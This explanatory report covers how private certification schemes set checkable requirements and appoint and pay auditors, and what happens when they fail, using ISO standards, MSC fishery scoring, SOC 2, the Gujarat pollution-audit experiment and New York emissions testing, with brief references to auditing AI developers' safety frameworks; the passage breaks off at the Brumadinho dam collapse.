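# How private certification schemes check compliance: auditors, monitoring, enforcement, and their use for AI developers

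## What certification is and who does what in it

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, an organisation or a person meets a stated set of requirements, called a standard. An auditor collects evidence on whether a firm meets the standard, and a certification body uses that evidence to decide whether to issue a certificate. People who never see the evidence then rely on the certificate. Private certification schemes cover electrical goods, timber, food and much else. More than one million organisations across 189 countries use ISO 9001, the best-known standard for how a firm manages quality, according to *ISO 9001:2026* by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

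### What a buyer cannot see

Matus (2010), in *Standardization, Certification, and Labeling*, uses an apple to explain the need for certification. A shopper can judge the apple's colour and firmness before paying and its taste after eating it, but can never find out from the apple how the farming affected the river next to the orchard. Economists call goods with this last kind of hidden quality credence goods, because the buyer has to take them on trust.

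The economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show how a market can shrink or collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, which is called information asymmetry. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will offer no more than an average car is worth. Owners of better cars then keep them, the average falls, and the next buyer offers less. In the extreme case, nobody sells a car. Sellers cannot solve this by vouching for their own cars, because the owner of a bad car can give the same assurance. An honest seller therefore has as much to gain from a credible outside check as a buyer does.

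Someone who buys a bad car finds out and complains. But if a certified orchard pollutes the river, the people downstream bear the harm, and the farmer and the shopper who buys the apples may never notice that the certificate was wrong.

In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) divide hidden qualities further. An outsider could establish some of them with enough repeated observation, such as whether software treats groups of people differently. They call the rest "Potemkin" attributes, which only an insider can know, such as how thoroughly the maker tested the software before selling it. To check these, someone has to inspect the maker from the inside.

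Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. A firm can hold a certificate without meeting the requirements, which better auditing can fix. A firm can also meet every requirement of a standard that does little to achieve its goal, and better auditing does not solve that problem.

### First, second and third parties

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and its sister body IEC, for electrical technology, publish the official vocabulary of the field. In it ISO/IEC (2020) sort checks by the position of whoever performs them:

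- A first-party check is one that a firm makes of itself or its own product.
- A second-party check comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as a customer or a consumer group.
- A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the supplier and has no such interest.

An audit by an outside consultant is still a first-party check if the consultant works on the audited firm's behalf and under its control. When a retailer sends an outside auditor to a supplier, the check is second-party. Regulators who enforce consumer-protection law also count as second parties because they stand in for users.

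These definitions do not depend on who pays the auditor. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (McAllister, 2012) uses "third party" for a private auditor paid by the regulated firm, which is the usual arrangement. An auditor free of the client's control could still be less objective because it wants next year's contract. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows for this possibility by defining independence (freedom from another's control) separately from impartiality (objectivity about the result).

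The name of the written statement at the end also depends on who makes it and whom it is about. A firm's statement about itself is called a declaration. A third party's statement is called certification, or accreditation if it is about a body that does the checking.

### The actors and what passes between them

The scheme owner writes the standard and the rules for checking it. ISO/IEC (2025) note in a draft guide to such schemes that the owner can be a public authority, a trade association, a campaigning organisation or a certification body itself. ISO is a special case because it writes standards that others certify against, and it tells anyone who wants a certificate to find an external certification body.

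The certification body employs or hires the auditors and grants, suspends or withdraws certificates. An accreditation body examines whether the certification body is competent and impartial. The relying party is the buyer, insurer, regulator or member of the public who acts on the certificate.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Certification body | The standard, the rules for checking, permission to certify; sanctions for poor work |
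| Certification body | Scheme owner | Reports and, in some schemes, fees |
| Firm | Certification body | Application, fees, access to sites, records and staff |
| Auditor | Certification body | Evidence and findings |
| Certification body | Firm | A certificate and the right to use a mark, or a refusal; later, perhaps, suspension or withdrawal |
| Accreditation body | Certification body | Approval, repeated assessment, loss of approval |
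| Firm | Relying party | The certificate or mark |

The certification body generally doesn't pass the evidence on to the relying party, which gets a page or a logo instead. The relying party usually has no contract with anyone who did the checking, and has limited recourse if the check was poor. According to the draft guide, a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

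Sanctions are also limited. A private body can fine or close a factory only if a contract or a law gives it that power. It can withdraw a certificate or mark it has granted, which is why the ISO/IEC draft advises scheme owners to control the use of certificates and marks through a legally enforceable agreement, such as a licence. The effect of a withdrawal depends on how much the relying parties care about it.

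### From application to certificate

Suppose a factory making valves wants an ISO 9001 certificate because a large customer has started to ask for one. The manager applies to an accredited certification body and states the scope, which is what the certificate will cover, say two sites and the design and manufacture of valves. The certification body works out how many days the audit needs, which records and shifts to sample, and which auditors know the trade. The two sides sign a contract that sets the fee.

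CertBetter's trade guide *ISO 9001:2026 What We Know So Far and How to Prepare* describes the audit's two stages. In stage 1, an auditor reads the factory's procedures and judges whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, auditors visit the factory, ask people what they do when a valve fails its pressure test, and compare the answers with the procedures and records. If they find gauges on one line that are past their calibration date, they record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, and grade it major or minor. The factory then has to find and correct the cause by a deadline.

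The auditors then send their report to the certification body. A reviewer there considers whether the evidence is adequate and whether the auditors collected it by the rules, and the body decides whether to certify the factory. ISO/IEC treat this decision, rather than the site visit, as the defining step. If the body approves, the factory receives a certificate that states its scope. The certificate covers both sites and all the valves, although the auditors saw only some of the records on a few days, so its reliability depends heavily on how they chose the sample.

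Auditors come back every year for a shorter surveillance audit, and after three years the factory goes through recertification. If the gauges are out of date again and the factory does nothing about it, the certification body can suspend the certificate and eventually withdraw it.

### Products, management systems and people

The valve factory's certificate covers its management system, meaning the procedures the firm uses to run itself, and not the valves it makes. A customer who reads "ISO 9001" on the box as a promise about the valve has misread it, and this is probably the easiest mistake to make with certificates in general.

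Product certification covers the product itself, such as a valve. The ISO/IEC draft classifies product schemes largely by what happens after the first test. In the simplest type, the certification body tests samples of a design and certifies that design. The certification doesn't cover valves the factory makes later, though the maker may declare that they match the design. In another type, the body certifies one whole batch. Other types add repeated sampling. Samples from shops show how storage and transport affect the product, but by the time a fault appears, customers already have it. Samples from the factory can reveal a fault before the goods spread through the market, but they don't show damage from storage or transport. Some schemes sample from both places, and some also audit the management system.

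How much an outsider can learn from a management-system certificate depends heavily on the standard. *Surveying the Landscape* (Vollmer 2010) notes that ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, requires no particular change on the ground. Each firm improves on its own starting point, so a dirty plant that is getting slightly cleaner can hold the certificate. Critics object that a firm can present trivial changes as an achievement.

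Certification of persons assesses an individual's competence. For example, a welder or machine inspector passes an examination and receives a certificate that belongs to them rather than to their employer.

Each kind of certifier has its own international rules. The numbers confuse newcomers, because ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 contain requirements for firms, while the 17000 series, as ANSI explains, contains requirements for the bodies that check them:

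- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services. The edition that ISO/IEC (2012) published is due for replacement, and the public comment period that DIN (2026), the German standards institute, ran on the final draft closed on 28 October 2026.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that certify management systems, and lays down the audit method in some detail, from the calculation of audit time to the upkeep of the certificate.
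- ISO/IEC 17024 governs bodies that certify persons.
- ISO/IEC 17011 governs accreditation bodies, from which ISO/IEC (2017) require competence, consistent operation and impartiality.

Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011. The organisation that links them worldwide, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), took over from the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation on 1 January 2026.

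### Testing, inspection and rating

Testing means determining a characteristic by a set procedure, for example the pressure at which a valve leaks. The result can be a number with no verdict. Inspection means examining a thing and deciding whether it conforms, by measurement or professional judgement. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of weighing shampoo bottles from one batch to see whether each holds 700 ml, give or take 20 ml, and the verdict applies to the bottles weighed.

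Certification can use both as evidence. It adds a review, a decision and a statement that may cover far more than the items examined, and in most schemes a commitment to keep checking. The categories overlap in practice. For instance, the private assessors for the US Defense Department's cybersecurity certification have to meet ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026).

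A rating shows how well something does, while a plain certificate shows only that it passed. LEED, the American scheme for green buildings, adds up points to award a silver, gold or platinum rating, and Vollmer notes that it gives extra points for innovation. Ratings give a firm that has already passed a reason to improve. But a total can hide a weak result on one item behind strong results on others, which is a problem when a single failure can cause serious harm.

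### How voluntary schemes become compulsory

Most private schemes are formally voluntary, but large buyers can put pressure on suppliers to join. They seem to matter more than shoppers' goodwill, since Vollmer put certified products at under 10 percent of any market in 2010. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies forests and their timber, was founded after campaigners failed to get governments to agree on an effective forestry treaty. It had no legal force, but when a chain the size of Home Depot buys FSC-certified timber, a sawmill that wants the contract has little choice but to get certified. Vollmer calls the evidence that large firms now require certificates from suppliers anecdotal, though he also describes the ISO 14000 family of environmental standards as a de facto requirement for international business in many industries. Governments add to the pressure through their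 own purchasing.

McAllister traces the private inspection industry back to the 1800s, when marine insurers hired inspectors to check whether the ships carrying insured goods were seaworthy. An insurer makes an unusually good relying party because it loses money when the check is wrong.

The law is the most direct route. The European Union's emissions trading scheme, which began in 2005, covered more than 11,000 plants in thirty countries by the time McAllister wrote. Each plant had to report its carbon dioxide emissions every year and hire an accredited private verifier to judge whether the report was free of material errors, meaning errors above 2 or 5 percent, depending on the plant. Strictly, this is verification, a check of a claim about past events, but the parties relate to each other as they do in certification. California and Massachusetts wrote similar duties into their own climate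 rules. For many years the US government also relied on a private commission to confirm that hospitals treating Medicare patients met its health and safety conditions. In such cases the firm can no longer opt out of the check, and the state depends on auditors it does not employ.

Companies that develop artificial intelligence are among the newest subjects of such checks. In 2021, Cihon and colleagues surveyed the field and found a handful of programmes and proposals, including a government scheme already running in Malta and plans at the European Commission. Attention has since moved to frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Many publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their own models. Outsiders mostly cannot observe whether a developer follows its framework. California law now uses the term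 "independent verification organization" for a state-designated auditor who would check this.

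## Turning a standard into requirements an auditor can check

An auditor cannot check an aim such as "fish sustainably" or "keep customers' data safe", because two competent people could assess the same firm and reach opposite conclusions. The scheme owner first has to break the aim into statements that can be shown to be true or false with evidence.

### From an aim to acceptable evidence

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which the conservation group WWF and the food company Unilever founded in 1997, owns a standard for fisheries that catch wild fish. Independent certification bodies do the assessing. The Marine Stewardship Council's *MSC Fisheries Standard* (2022) begins with the aim that fishing should not deplete the stock, and gets from there to evidence in four steps:

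1. The aim becomes an indicator. The stock has to be large enough to stay highly productive, with a low probability that fishing is removing too many of the adults that produce young fish.
2. The indicator gets a reference point, which is the stock size at which there is an appreciable risk that too few young fish will join the stock.
3. The requirement gets a number. The probability that the stock is above the reference point must be at least 70 percent for a score of 60, 80 percent for a score of 80 and 95 percent for a score of 100. A score of 80 or more also depends on a second test, which compares the stock with the size that gives the largest sustainable catch.
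4. The standard limits what counts as evidence. If nobody has estimated the stock against these points, the auditors can use a substitute measure, but they have to justify it. If they rely on recent fishing pressure, they have to show that it has been low enough for long enough for the stock to have reached the required size.

A checkable requirement also needs a rule for missing evidence. Stocks of anchovies, krill and similar species can get a stricter target because so many predators eat them. Auditors use several criteria to decide whether a stock is important enough as prey, and they have to assume that it meets any criterion for which there is no information. A fishery therefore can't avoid the stricter target by failing to collect data.

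The target for these species gives the vague phrase "ecosystem needs" a measurable meaning, which by default is 75 percent of the stock that would exist without fishing. A fishery can justify a lower figure, down to 40 percent, with a credible ecosystem model or robust data. It has to show, among other things, that fishing the stock does not reduce any other group of species by more than 70 percent.

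The rules for auditors are in a separate document, the Marine Stewardship Council's *MSC Fisheries Certification Process* (2022). Auditors can generally use only information that was available by the last day of the site visit, though the two sides can agree in writing to allow another 30 days. Auditors have to write down why the fishery does or doesn't meet each point they score. The council also publishes a log of answers to auditors' questions about what its requirements mean.

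Auditors still have to use judgement. *Micro-Level Interactions in the Compliance Processes of Transnational Private Governance* (Auld and Renckens, 2018) describes earlier case studies of two Russian forestry companies. The FSC's general standard had to be turned into specific requirements for each company, and the result depended on the individual auditors' knowledge, experience and personal disposition.

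### Results, practices and procedures

A requirement can concern what happens in the world, what people do, or how a firm manages itself. The valve factory from the previous section could face all three:

| Requirement on | Example | What an auditor can conclude | How to meet it on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | No more than 1 valve in 10,000 leaks in its first year | The valves met the target over the period measured | Pick a flattering period, or don't log complaints |
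| Practices | Workers pressure-test every valve before shipping | Workers ran the test in the cases the auditor saw or sampled | Run the test during the audit and fill in the log for other days |
| Management procedures | The firm sets quality targets, reviews failures and corrects their causes | The firm has a system and can show people using it | Buy a template manual, set easy targets and hold reviews that change nothing |

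Requirements on results are closest to the aim, but they work badly for rare disasters. A plant with a one in twenty chance of a serious explosion each year has an 86 percent chance of having none during a three-year certificate. A plant with a one in a thousand chance each year has a 99.7 percent chance. Three years without an explosion are therefore weak evidence that a buyer is dealing with the safer plant. Results also depend on luck and on outsiders. A fish stock can shrink because the sea warms or another country's boats overfish it.

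A practice is easier to check than a result because an auditor can watch it directly. But whoever writes the standard has to be right that the practice produces the intended result at every firm the standard covers. Singapore set up its own green-building scheme partly because it considered the American LEED standard unsuitable for the tropics, according to *Certifiably Sustainable?* (2010), a National Research Council report on a certification workshop.

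Requirements about procedures can apply to almost any firm, which helps explain how one standard, such as ISO 9001, can serve both a valve maker and a hospital. But a firm can pass by setting itself a modest goal and meeting it, as it can under ISO 14001. A speaker in *The Future in Focus*, from the certification body LRQA, says that a workplace-safety certificate does not require any particular level of safety either.

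The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) combines different kinds of requirements. Its auditors score the state of the stock, which is a result, and also the strategy for managing the catch. To score 60, the strategy need only be likely to work, based on experience or "plausible argument". To score 80, there must be evidence that the strategy is meeting its objectives, or it must have been "tested". The MSC defines "tested" as some sort of structured logical argument and analysis that supports the choice, so a trial at sea isn't required. A fishery could therefore get a good score for its strategy by arguing well for a plan that is failing. The separate score for the stock would probably expose the failure, which is a strong reason to pair every important procedural requirement with a required result.

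### How fishery scores become a pass or a fail

One participant in the National Research Council's workshop said, "we need a common yardstick, not necessarily just a height requirement". The MSC uses both a common measure and a minimum requirement. Its standard has three principles, covering the stock, the wider environment and management. *Testing the sensitivity of fishery assessment scores* (2024) counts nine components under these principles, 27 to 29 indicators under the components, and 78 to 93 individual points under the indicators, which auditors score.

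The council issued version 3.1 of its rules in July 2024, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Fisheries certification scheme documents*. The pass marks in its current summary, the Marine Stewardship Council's *How the MSC Fisheries Standard Works*, match those in version 3.0:

- Every indicator must score at least 60.
- Every principle must average at least 80.
- Every indicator that scores from 60 to 79 brings a condition, which is an improvement the fishery has to make to keep its certificate.

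Suppose a principle has four indicators of equal weight:

| | Indicator scores | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery A | 95, 95, 75, 65 | 82.5 | Meets the principle, with two conditions |
| Fishery B | 95, 95, 75, 59 | 81 | Fails |

Fishery B's average is well above 80, but one indicator is below the floor, so the certification body must refuse the certificate. The floor prevents a high average from hiding the very weakest results. In a real assessment, auditors would not write down 59. They normally score in steps of five, and when an indicator falls short of 60, they explain the failure in words instead of giving a number.

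The intermediate scores are less exact than they look. A fishery that meets all the requirements at the 60 level gets 65 if it also meets "a few" of those at the 80 level, 70 if it meets "some" and 75 if it meets "most". When auditors adapt the standard list of indicators, they must weight components equally within a principle and indicators equally within a component, so an indicator counts for more if it shares its component with fewer others.

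A condition must also be checkable. The Marine Stewardship Council requires a deadline, yearly milestones with quantitative measures, and a plan that brings the score up to 80, normally within the life of the certificate. If a condition only asks for better processes or less uncertainty, the certification body must explain what ecological or management outcome the change should lead to.

A fishery with the blue MSC label may still have more to improve than buyers realise. If its stock scores 60, there may be a 30 percent chance that the stock is already below the danger point. The auditors then also score the plan for rebuilding the stock. At the lowest acceptable score, rebuilding can take up to 20 years or two generations of the fish, whichever is shorter. Meanwhile, the fishery can sell its catch under the label if its other scores are high enough. This is defensible if the label keeps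 the fishery working on the problem, but it means the label doesn't guarantee that the stock is healthy.

Scores may also depend on who does the scoring. Auld and Renckens examined all 312 fisheries that sought MSC certification from 1999 to November 2015 and found considerable differences between certification bodies in scores, length of assessments and objections from outsiders. These differences don't prove that some bodies were lenient. Only 33 of the fisheries entered before 2006, so bodies that joined the scheme at different times may have assessed different kinds of fishery. Competition for clients may also have played a part.

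### What management-system certificates show about results

LRQA points out that firms with a management-system certificate might perform better for two reasons. Better firms may be the ones that choose certification, and certification may improve the firms that get it. A buyer choosing a supplier can benefit either way, but a regulator who wants to make certification compulsory needs certification itself to improve firms, because compulsion would bring in firms that would never have volunteered.

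The best-known favourable results come from studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities that count as major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. A companion paper on nearly 3,700 facilities (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) estimated that certified facilities also complied with the law better than they would have without certification. It took each facility's compliance history into account, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects law-abiding facilities choosing to certify.

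By contrast, data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities show that plants environmental regulators had recently fined were more likely to get an ISO 14001 certificate, perhaps because they had a reputation to repair. After certification, regulators fined them just as often as similar uncertified plants. Fines are an imperfect measure because they depend on where inspectors look, but the sample is large and provides direct evidence against treating the certificate as a sign of a clean record.

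Aravind and Christmann (2011) found a plausible reason for the mixed results. They separated certified facilities by how seriously they had implemented the standard. Low implementers had not invested much time or money in maintaining and updating their systems, as Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains. Their environmental performance was not significantly different from that of uncertified facilities, while the high implementers did better. As a group, certified facilities showed no significant advantage. Firms that put effort into a management system may also make an effort in other ways, so the system may not account for all of the difference. A buyer cannot tell from a certificate how seriously a firm has implemented the standard.

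Later studies have not settled the matter:

- *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared 66 certified Swedish manufacturers with 50 uncertified ones over 12 years, in six environmental areas, and found no statistically significant differences. With so few firms, the study could have missed a modest effect.
- Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016), in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, looked at US makers of transport equipment. Certification significantly reduced toxic releases among the top 10 percent of polluters, which suggests that an average across all firms could hide a benefit where there is most to clean up.
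- Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and Díaz de Junguitu González de Durana (2020), in *Environmental management certification and environmental performance*, read 414 environmental statements from Spanish organisations in EMAS, a similar European scheme. Third parties had verified the statements, which held about 6,700 indicators. Only 48.27 percent of the indicators showed a net improvement. There was no uncertified group to compare them with, so some might have become worse without the scheme.
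- Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi, in *The Impact of ISO 14001 on Firm Environmental and Economic Performance*, used data on 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018 and linked the standard to lower carbon intensity, meaning lower emissions for the size of the business.

*ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) called the earlier findings "scattered and inconclusive". This is partly because researchers have no agreed measure of environmental performance and use different ones, from toxic releases to fines.

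The evidence from California on ISO 9001, the quality standard, looks better for business than for safety. Among employers that stayed in business, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at those that adopted the standard. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

In some settings, a management-system certificate probably raises the odds that a firm performs well, but it's weak evidence about any particular firm. Someone who needs to know about emissions or injuries also needs the emissions or injury figures.

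### What a narrow scope leaves out

An accurate certificate can still leave out the main risk. Suppose cracked castings cause most valve bursts, and the valve company makes its castings at a third site. If the certificate covers only "design and assembly of valves" at the other two sites, no auditor has to visit the foundry. A customer could easily take "design and assembly" to mean everything the company does.

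Firms have honest reasons to narrow the scope, such as cost or wanting to start with one site. The scheme owner can still prohibit the omissions that would most help a firm pass. Under Marine Stewardship Council rules, auditors must score the whole target stock, including what other fleets catch, so a careful fleet cannot get a good score for an overfished stock by pointing to its own small share. If auditors drop a species from the list of target stocks after the site visit, they must assess it under the environmental principle instead.

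Other exclusions protect the label without shutting the offender down. When a court convicts someone of shark finning (cutting off a shark's fins and discarding the body), the fishery has to take the vessel involved off its certificate for two years. That vessel can keep fishing, and the fishery's other vessels can stay on the certificate, so a fish buyer has to know whether a particular vessel is covered.

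A scheme can also leave out an entire subject. In 2010, the National Research Council observed that the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), possibly the most credible fishery scheme, did not address social concerns. An early MSC certificate was therefore not evidence of decent conditions on board, because the audits did not cover them. The MSC has since added rules on forced and child labour, and a new version took effect on 18 June 2026, according to the MSC.

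To detect a narrow scope, a reader has to start from the harm and work back to the certificate:

- Work out where the harm would begin, and look for that site and activity by name in the scope statement.
- Compare the sites on the certificate with the firm's own list of sites. A head office address alone says little about a factory.
- Read the verbs literally. "Design", "assembly" and "sales" do not include manufacture.
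- Check the dates and the edition of the standard, and ask for any annex that lists sites or exclusions.
- Ask who does the outsourced work, and whether anyone has audited them.

### When the firm describes its own controls

In the schemes described so far, someone other than the firm writes most of the detailed requirements. Firms write more of the requirements themselves for SOC 2 reports, which many software and cloud companies use to reassure customers about data security. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion and is not a certificate, although companies often advertise it as one.

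The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes general criteria, for example that a firm should let only authorized people access its systems. The firm chooses the controls, or specific safeguards and checks, it will use to meet the criteria. It then describes its system in writing, and its managers formally assert that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. An independent accountant examines these claims. A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on the description and on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

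Two payroll companies could both receive a clean SOC 2 opinion even if one has stricter controls. One might give its staff physical security keys and review everyone's access rights each month, while the other uses passwords with a code sent to a phone and reviews access once a year. Both could receive the clean opinion because each did what it described and the accountant judged both sets of controls suitable. A customer who asks only whether a company has a SOC 2 report will treat the two as equivalent.

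Letting firms write their own controls makes sense because a fixed list of safeguards would suit some firms badly and go out of date as attackers change their methods, and a firm usually knows its own system better than the AICPA does. But the firm has an incentive to promise little. "Managers review access rights periodically" is much harder to fail than "managers review access rights by the fifth of each month". The accountant can object that a control is too weak to meet the criteria, but a lot then depends on that one judgement. The safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves have the same problem.

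The firm also has considerable control over scope. Every SOC 2 report covers security, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing are optional. The description may cover only one of the firm's products. It may also leave out the controls of a supplier, such as the data centre that holds the customer's files. Accountants call this the carve-out method. Some controls work only if the customer also acts, for instance by telling the payroll company when an employee leaves.

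Access to the full report partly makes up for all this. Customers can usually get it, often after signing a confidentiality agreement, whereas an ISO 9001 customer would see a one-page certificate. The useful parts are the description, the list of exclusions and the tests that failed. A Type 2 report can carry a clean opinion and still list failures, if the accountant decided they did not stop the firm from meeting the criteria. A customer who would be badly hurt by one of those failures may reasonably disagree.

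## Choosing and paying the auditor

An accountant can report that a firm's security controls are too weak, but the firm usually chooses and pays the accountant. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every third-party audit market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. Auditors in almost every scheme therefore have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be hired again the next year.

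### Five ways to appoint and pay

| Who chooses and pays | Honesty | Cost | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited firm | The auditor can lose the client by reporting failures | Firms shop around, and the price can fall below the cost of doing the work | The firm can pick a specialist in its trade and keep them for years |
| A buyer | The auditor has no need to please the firm, but may look only at what the buyer cares about | Several buyers may each pay to audit the same factory | Large buyers can afford specialists, small ones mostly can't |
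| An insurer | The insurer loses money if it misses a risk it covers | The cost goes into the premium | Claims records show what tends to go wrong, but say little about new or very rare risks |
| A pooled fund, with random assignment | The firm can't dismiss the auditor, though it can still offer a bribe | Someone has to set the fee, collect the money and run the draw | A draw can send the wrong specialist unless the pool is sorted by trade |
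| The state | Inspectors have no client to keep, but can face bribes or political pressure | Taxpayers or a levy pay, and budgets limit the number of checks | The state has to compete with industry for skilled staff |

Having the audited firm pay the auditor has two advantages. The firm that profits from the certificate bears the cost, and the supply of auditors can grow with demand. Auld and Renckens found that the number of fisheries starting an assessment rose from just under five a year to almost 28 after large supermarket chains began promising in 2006 to sell MSC-certified fish. New certification bodies came in to do the work. A government inspectorate would have needed a bigger budget first. McAllister notes that the US Food and Drug Administration inspected only 115,000 of the 9.1 million food shipments that entered the country in 2006.

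Credit ratings offer some evidence on what happens when the people who use an assessment pay for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. But a buyer who pays for an audit can rarely stop other buyers from benefiting for free, so each would rather wait for someone else to pay. Buyers also may not care about harm to others, such as pollution in a river downstream of the factory.

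An insurer that has to pay for damage to a river has a reason to prevent it, but only up to the limit of the policy. If a disaster could cost $5 billion and the policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer would cover only one percent of that loss, so it has little reason to pay for a check thorough enough for the full risk.

### The pollution audit experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court introduced private environmental audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor visits each of the more polluting plants three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

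Under the rules, an audit firm could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to hire a private auditor under these rules. They randomly placed 233 plants under the new arrangement for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

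- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced re-audits, repeating a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-audits. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

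Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-audited a sample of plants under the old arrangement, whose auditors had not been warned that this could happen. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, these auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit and 73 percent as between 75 and 100 percent of it. The re-audits found 59 percent of plants over the limit and only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

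The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new arrangement still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-audits.

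About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

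Honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

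The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant under the new arrangement got all four. The researchers argue that the parts depended on one another. Without re-audits, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-audits. And random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the work. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which may indicate that the bonus had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

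The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. They also warned that over a longer period the re-auditors might start colluding with the auditors. Pollution is unusually well suited to re-auditing because a second team can take the same measurement at the same pipe a few days later.

### Competition between auditors

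A fixed fee alone does not make auditors honest if customers can still choose between them. New York State sets the price of a vehicle emissions test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, and licenses private garages to do it. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. A garage's pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since 7 percent of cars failed, each extra competitor meant that roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed passed instead.

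Areas with many garages differ from areas with few, and the researchers could not assign competitors at random. But they made several comparisons that point to leniency:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby.
- The effect appeared mainly in cars built before 2001. A mechanic can pass a faulty car by clearing the error codes in its computer, and the rules made this easier for older cars.
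- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition made no clear difference to their results.
- New garages, which needed customers most, responded at least three times as strongly to nearby competitors as established ones.

The test fee was a small part of what a garage could lose. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer can spend thousands of dollars on repairs.

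Fisheries certification has far fewer audit firms, and Auld and Renckens describe MSC assessment as close to a duopoly. Moody Marine, later part of Intertek, carried out 37 percent of the assessments up to November 2015, and Food Certification International carried out 15 percent. The evidence that fisheries chose easier auditors is mixed. Before 2007, Moody gave the 17 fisheries it certified an average score of 88, while a stricter competitor, SGS, gave its four an average of 83 and then took on only four more. But Food Certification International, which entered the market in 2007, grew quickly even though its average score, 85, was lower than Moody's 87 in the same period. Its certifications took an average of 555 days, compared with 864 at Moody, so fisheries may have cared more about speed.

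Competing certification bodies may still use some of the same assessors. Of 281 people who assessed fisheries for the MSC, 54 had worked for at least two certification bodies. One former Moody assessor was on all of the first four teams at Food Certification International. This brings experience to new certification bodies, but a fishery that switches bodies may not get a fresh opinion. Fairtrade International uses a single auditor, FLOCERT, so producers can't shop for a lenient auditor within the scheme. However, if FLOCERT audits poorly, the scheme has no competing auditor to replace it.

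### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, at an iron-ore mine owned by the company Vale. The mud killed 270 people, or 272 counting the unborn children of two victims, as the families do. Vale had to file declarations from engineers that the dam was stable. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had signed such declarations in 2018.

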